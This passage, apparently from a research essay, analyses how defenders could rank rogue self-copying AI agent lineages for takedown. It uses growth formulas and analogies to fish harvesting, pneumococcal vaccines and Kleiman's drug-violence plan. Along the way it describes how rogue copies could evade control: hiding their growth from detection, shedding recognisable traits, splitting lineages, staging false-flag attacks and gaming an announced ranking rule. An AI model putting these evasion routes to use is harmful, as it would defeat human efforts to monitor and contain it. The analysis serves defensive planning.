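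The competition for insecure devices carries over more directly to rogue AI. Kimwolf runs mostly on Android TV boxes, the same kind of device that Zhou and Freeman used to run a language model split into parts. A rogue AI that spread to such boxes would find botnets already there, some of them able to remove competitors. If police disabled those botnets but left the boxes insecure, they could free the boxes for the AI to take over, just as the end of Rapper Bot freed devices for Aisuru.

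## Which ranking rule selects for what

Defenders could rank lineages by size, noisiness, harm done or copying speed, or they could take down copies at random. In the invented population below, each ranking puts a different lineage first.

| Lineage | Copies | Doubling time without takedowns | Chance per day that defenders notice a given copy | Serious incidents per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 10 days | 1% | 5 |
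| B | 2,500 | 8 days | 15% | 5 |
| C | 1,200 | 8 days | 2% | 40 |
| D | 300 | 3 days | 2% | 0 |

Lineage A is the largest, B the most visible, C the most harmful and D the fastest-growing. D is easy to overlook because it is small and has hurt nobody, but without takedowns it would outnumber A in 19 days. Random takedowns would hit A most often, but only because it has 60% of the copies.

| Ranking rule | What defenders need to know | What it selects against | What it leaves alone | How it fails |
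|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | Which copies are related, and how many there are | Being common | Small lineages, whatever their traits | Large lineages split or look unrelated, or copies outgrow the defenders' capacity |
| Visibility | Only what sets off alarms | Noisiness | Quiet copies, however fast or harmful | Quiet, fast lineages take over |
| Harm done | Which lineage caused each incident | Harm that defenders can trace | Lineages that have done no harm yet | Defenders blame the wrong lineage, or act after the damage |
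| Growth rate per copy | How each lineage's numbers change over time | Fast copying | Slow lineages, however harmful | Small lineages give poor estimates, and some growth goes unseen |
| Random choice | Where copies are, including quiet ones | Nothing | Every difference between variants | Finding copies without following alarms takes enormous effort |

Choosing at random from a list of detected copies still selects for quietness, as ranking by visibility does, because noisy copies are more likely to be on the list.

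### Ranking by growth rate

Ranking by size acts on speed only after a fast lineage has become large. Defenders could act on replication propensity directly by giving each variant a removal rate that depends on how fast it copies:

d = e × (1 + κ(r − r̄))

Here e is still the average removal rate, and r̄ is the average replication propensity of all running copies. κ, measured in days, sets how strongly defenders respond to replication speed. If κ is 10 days, a variant with a replication propensity 0.05 per day above average has a removal rate 50% above average.

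For two variants, the removal rates differ by eκΔr. Subtracting this from the fast variant's copying advantage gives

s = Δr(1 − eκ)

This formula doesn't depend on the fast variant's share of the population, so the slow variant gains on the fast one whenever eκ exceeds 1. With e at 0.10 per day, that requires κ above 10 days. If κ is 20 days and Δr is 0.05, s is −0.05, and the ratio of fast to slow copies halves every two weeks.

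This avoids the main drawback of ranking by numbers, which is that it helps fast variants while they are rare. With κ at 20 days, a fast variant that makes up 1% of the population has a removal rate of about 0.20, twice that of the slow majority.

Takedown capacity still limits which values of κ work. A removal rate can't be negative, and with Δr at 0.05, any κ above 20 days would make the slow variant's rate negative once it became rare enough. Defenders who want the formula to work at every share therefore have to keep κ between 10 and 20 days. If the population doubles and e falls to 0.05, no κ works at every share. A small team could still succeed early if the fast variant started below half of the population. Even with e held at only 0.025, defenders could then shrink that variant's share by aiming every takedown at it.

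### Measuring growth from the copies that defenders see

Defenders can't observe replication propensity directly. They see net growth, which already includes the effect of their own takedowns. Suppose they put net growth into the rule by mistake. Once removal rates have settled, the selection coefficient is

s = Δr / (1 + eκ)

This is always positive, so the fast variant keeps its advantage however large κ is. With κ at 20 days, the advantage shrinks to a third. Heavy takedowns make the fast variant look slow, so defenders ease off. To avoid this mistake, defenders have to add their removals back before comparing variants.

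Small lineages also give unreliable estimates. If defenders count n₁ copies of a lineage and then n₂ copies T days later, chance alone gives their growth estimate a standard error of about

√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) / T

Suppose a fast lineage starts with 100 copies, would double every three days without removals, and loses copies to removal at a rate of 0.10 per day. If defenders detect one copy in ten, they count 10 at first and about 25 a week later. The growth rate estimated from those two counts has a standard error of 0.053 per day, as large as the difference between the fast and slow variants in the example. After two weeks the standard error falls to 0.024, but by then the lineage has more than 600 copies.

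If a lineage is equally hard to notice every day, defenders miss the same fraction in both counts, so the growth estimate isn't distorted. But if it becomes harder to notice, the estimate will be too low. For example, if defenders' chance of detecting its copies halved every two weeks, the estimate would be too low by 0.05 per day, and a fast variant would look slow. Ranking by growth can therefore favour lineages that hide their growth, much as Ofria's digital organisms hid their speed from a test.

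Defenders can also make the opposite error. If they install better detection software, every lineage will seem to grow, and the ones it detects best will seem to grow fastest.

### Removing the fastest-growing fish

An experiment with Atlantic silversides, a small fish that lives for about a year, comes close to ranking by growth. David Conover and Stephan Munch published the first results in 2002. *Contrasting genomic shifts underlie parallel phenotypic evolution in response to fishing*, by Therkildsen, Wilder and colleagues, describes six populations of about 1,000 adults. The experimenters removed 90% of each population every generation. They took the largest fish from two populations, the smallest from two others and a random selection from the remaining two. All the fish were the same age when measured, so the largest had grown fastest.

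Taking the largest fish produced the heaviest catch at first. Scientific American's *Study Questions Wisdom of Harvesting Only the Largest Fish* reports that after four generations, the total catch from populations that had lost their smallest fish weighed twice as much as that from populations that had lost their largest. The average fish caught also weighed twice as much. Random harvesting left fish size unchanged, according to Mail & Guardian's *Throw back the big ones, says new fish study* (2002).

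The experiment suggests that removing the fastest individuals can slow a whole population within a few generations, as long as speed is heritable. Slower growth means a smaller catch for a fishing industry, but defenders would consider slower copying a success.

The fisheries scientist Ray Hilborn objected that the experiment had shown only that growth rates are heritable, not what would happen in a realistic fishery. Simulations in *Darwinian fisheries science needs to consider realistic fishing pressures* partly support this objection. They suggest that the experiment produced 2.5 to 5 times as much change as realistic fishing would have over the same period, although 30 generations of realistic fishing could have comparable effects. *The evolutionary legacy of size-selective harvesting extends from genes to populations* reports that removing the largest 75% of zebrafish for five generations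 had only a weak effect on how fast young fish grew.

Defenders would also apply less pressure than Conover and Munch did. With e at 0.10, they would remove about a quarter of the copies in the three days a fast variant takes to double. The experimenters could measure every fish, too. A silverside that grows quickly doesn't necessarily leave more offspring, whereas copying speed directly determines how many descendants a copy leaves.

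The two populations that lost their largest fish both evolved slower growth, but through mostly different genes. Only 0.9% of the genetic variants that changed most in each population were the same in both. Similarly, defenders might be able to predict that takedowns would leave slow copiers, even if they don't know which model or method those copiers would use.

Stopping the selection didn't undo all its effects. Salinas, Perez and colleagues (2012) studied the same populations after five further generations of random harvesting, in *The response of correlated traits following cessation of fishery-induced selection*. Growth rate and body size had partly recovered. The proportion of larvae surviving their first ten days no longer differed between the groups, but differences in the number of vertebrae remained. If defenders replaced a bad ranking rule with random takedowns, some of its side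 effects might likewise last.

### A vaccine against seven strains

Doctors have used something close to ranking by harm to fight the pneumococcus, a bacterium that lives harmlessly in many people's noses but sometimes causes meningitis or blood poisoning. It has more than 90 types, which differ in their outer coating. The vaccine PCV7 protects against the seven that caused most of the severe disease in the United States when researchers developed it. It also stops many children from carrying those types, so other types can take their place.

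*Effect of Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccination on Serotype-Specific Carriage and Invasive Disease* (Flasche, Van Hoek and colleagues, 2011) compared nose swabs from English families before and after the PCV7 vaccine was introduced in 2006. Among children under five, the share carrying a type the vaccine targets fell from 31.9% to 3.6%, while the share carrying another type rose from 15.3% to 45.3%. Overall carriage hardly changed, at 48.4% before and 51.0% after.

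Severe pneumococcal disease still fell after the vaccine was introduced. *Serotype-Specific Changes in Invasive Pneumococcal Disease after Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine Introduction* (Feikin, Kagucia and colleagues, 2013) pooled records from several countries and compared disease rates with those expected without the vaccine. The table gives the results for children under five at seven years after introduction.

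| Cause of severe disease | Rate compared with the expected rate |
|---|---|
| Types in the vaccine | 0.03 |
| Other types | 2.81 |
| All types | 0.49 |

Only five of the surveillance sites had data for the seventh year, but the overall rate had already fallen to 0.55 in the first year, when 19 sites contributed. The benefit can vary by place. Choi, Jit and colleagues (2011) note in *7-Valent Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccination in England and Wales* that disease from other types rose faster in England and Wales than in the United States.

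In England, among people under 60, the seven types targeted by the vaccine accounted for 62% of carriage and 56% of severe disease. They caused so much disease because they were common. They were no more dangerous per carrier than the other types, so their removal alone doesn't readily explain why disease fell overall. Flasche and colleagues attribute the fall to the types that replaced them, which were less likely to invade the body.

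Defenders who ranked lineages by total harm could remove a large lineage before a smaller one whose copies are each more harmful. A lineage of 8,000 copies that causes 80 incidents a month would rank above one of 200 copies that causes 40, even though each copy in the smaller lineage does 20 times as much harm. Removing the larger lineage might reduce harm if milder agents took over its machines, but the smaller lineage might take them over instead. Ranking by harm per copy would put the smaller lineage first.

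The vaccine also shows how a lineage can outlast the trait that defenders use to recognise it. Assad, La and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the mechanisms of vaccine-induced serotype replacement in Streptococcus pneumoniae*, sequenced 2,401 bacteria collected in France between 2002 and 2023, a period that included the later vaccine PCV13. They compared the spread of each genetic lineage among young children with two simplified scenarios. In one, lineages kept their original mix of coatings, so a coating could become more common only if the lineages carrying it spread. In the other, each lineage stayed as common as before, but its mix of coatings changed.

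The best match was a blend that gave 82% of the weight to the second history. Most lineages had survived by changing which coatings their members had. One lineage that mainly had coatings targeted by the vaccines declined after PCV13 arrived, then recovered with a coating that PCV13 didn't cover. By the end, it was nearly as common as before the first vaccine. Defenders who target a recognisable feature of a rogue AI lineage could likewise eliminate the feature while the lineage survives.

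A vaccine protects potential hosts instead of removing bacteria from people who already carry them, so it resembles a patch that blocks some variants better than others. Such a patch can select between variants, as takedowns do.

### Announcing the target in advance

These rules can also change behaviour before defenders remove anything. *Targeting Drug Violence in Mexico*, by the drug policy researcher Mark Kleiman (2011), proposed a plan that relied on this effect. The Mexican government would publish a scoring system for violence, counting killings, kidnappings and threats. After a few weeks, it would name the drug organisation with the worst score and publicly commit to destroying it. US police would concentrate on dealers who bought from that organisation, so that those dealers would switch to other suppliers. The process would then start again.

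Kleiman acknowledged that destroying one group would achieve little by itself, since others could replace its capacity. The benefit would come from the threat, because each remaining group would want to be less violent than at least one rival, leading to a "race to the bottom" in violence. According to *Triage in the Drug War* (The American Interest, 2012), the reason to concentrate on one group is that police can't dismantle every drug business at once but can put any one of them out of business.

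Mexico never tried the plan. *It's Time to Try the Kleiman Strategy in Mexico* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that Mexican officials told Kleiman it would be political suicide, because people would accuse the government of protecting the groups it hadn't targeted. The article says Mexico instead pursued the leaders of several organisations, which helped split three major groups into at least nine. An AI company that led takedowns could face a similar accusation if it targeted lineages based on its own models last.

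Agents built on language models could read a public announcement more easily than most criminals could. Whether they would respond depends on their goals. An agent instructed to spread would have a reason to cause less harm if this kept its lineage off the top of the list. An agent whose goal was to cause damage would have less reason to hold back, and one that never looked at the news wouldn't respond. Defenders could still select against harm by removing the agents that ignored the announcement.

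Small Wars Journal also cites the strategist Thomas Schelling's conditions for deterrence. A threat has to be credible and clearly communicated, and its targets must "be left some tolerable recourse." A less violent drug organisation could expect to stay in business for some time. If defenders intended to remove every rogue AI eventually, good behaviour would only delay removal, but delay is valuable to anything that copies itself. A lineage that doubled every three days would grow about a thousandfold in an extra month.

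That growth is also the biggest problem with using Kleiman's plan against rogue AI. If there were ten lineages and defenders needed two weeks to dismantle each one, they wouldn't start on the last for 18 weeks. By then, if it had room to grow, it would be about 6,000 times as large, even if it doubled only every ten days. Drug organisations don't grow like this, so police can deal with them one at a time. The plan would work against rogue AI only if defenders could hold the other lineages roughly steady in the meantime.

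A threat against a whole lineage might also fail to influence individual copies. If one copy gains by stealing money and the whole lineage shares the punishment, that copy has less reason to stop. For a similar reason, Kleiman wanted researchers to find out how far the leaders of drug organisations controlled killings. Copies with the same model and instructions might reach the same decision without a leader, but copies that had changed since they separated might not.

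A ranking rule also needs a definition of what to score, and Brookings (2016), an American think tank, points out that definitions of the most harmful behaviour can vary. Agents that knew the definition could switch to harm it didn't cover, or commit attacks that seemed to come from a rival. Kleiman said the data should be hard to manipulate through such "false flag" operations, but left open whether investigators could reliably link killings to particular groups.

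Announcing a rule makes most sense when the easiest way to comply with it is one defenders would welcome. Agents could respond to a rule based on harm by doing less harm, and to one based on growth by copying themselves more slowly, but they could also respond to either by hiding. Announcing a rule based on visibility or size would mainly prompt them to hide or split up.

### Working out who is responsible

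Ranking by number, harm or growth requires defenders to assign copies or incidents to the right lineage, but they may not even know at first that an AI is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025 with current and former US officials and policy analysts. Participants played senior US government officials in a scenario where a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They didn't know who was behind it until the second half, set a week later, when they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out and were spreading around the world.

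The players wanted very different responses depending on the attacker. If it was China, they thought the United States should prepare for further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They couldn't easily do both. They also identified measures that would help in either case, such as better defending critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

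The exercise shows how much the players' decisions depended on attribution, but not how well real investigators could attribute an attack, since the organisers told the players the answer. Choosing among lineages would require a more detailed answer than the players received, because knowing that a rogue AI caused an attack doesn't reveal which of four lineages it belonged to.

Confusing one variant with the other weakens selection even when defenders know that AI is responsible. Suppose they use the growth rule correctly but mistake a fifth of each variant's copies for the other variant. The difference between the removal rates shrinks to 60% of what they intended, because the mistakes reduce removals of fast copies and add removals of slow ones. With e at 0.10, κ must then exceed about 17 days, instead of 10, to reverse the fast variant's advantage. If they misidentify half of each variant's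 copies, the rule has no effect on selection.

Ranking by visibility needs no attribution, because defenders can respond to whatever sets off an alarm. This makes it the easiest rule to use in the first days of a crisis, even though it selects for copies that are harder to notice.

### Looking where nothing seems wrong

Random takedowns don't need attribution either, and they don't favour quiet copies. But defenders would have to inspect devices without waiting for signs of trouble. If 10,000 copies were spread among 100 million devices, defenders would find an average of one copy per 10,000 inspections. Removing 1,000 copies a day would take ten million daily inspections.

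Random inspection is more practical as a way to discover lineages than as a way to remove them. If a lineage is on a fraction f of devices, the chance of finding at least one copy in n inspections is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a lineage runs on a fraction f of devices, about 3/f random inspections give a 95% chance of finding at least one copy. Finding a lineage of 10,000 copies among 100 million devices would take about 30,000 inspections, however little traffic it sent. Finding one with 100 copies would take about three million. The inspections must also be able to recognise a quiet copy, or random sampling will miss it just as routine monitoring does.

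In the English pneumococcus study, researchers swabbed 382 people after the vaccine's introduction, without waiting for them to fall ill. They found several types that rarely or never caused severe disease, so hospital records alone would have missed them. But they found no one carrying types 1 or 8, which were both causing severe disease in England at the time. A sample of 382 would miss a type carried by one person in 1,000 about two times in three. Defenders similarly need random inspections to find common lineages that cause little noticeable harm, and reports of harm to find dangerous lineages that are too rare to show up reliably in a sample.

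The participants were also volunteers from families at selected medical practices, so they were not a truly random sample. Defenders would have the same problem if they could inspect only devices whose owners agreed, since rogue agents might survive best on devices that nobody looks after.

As a population grows, it takes fewer random inspections to find a given number of copies. In the earlier example with three variants, the noisy fast variant still accounted for most takedowns on day 66, although it made up only a quarter of the 3.8 million copies. If those copies were spread over 100 million devices, about 2,600 random inspections would find 100 of them, enough to show that the noisy variant was not in the majority.
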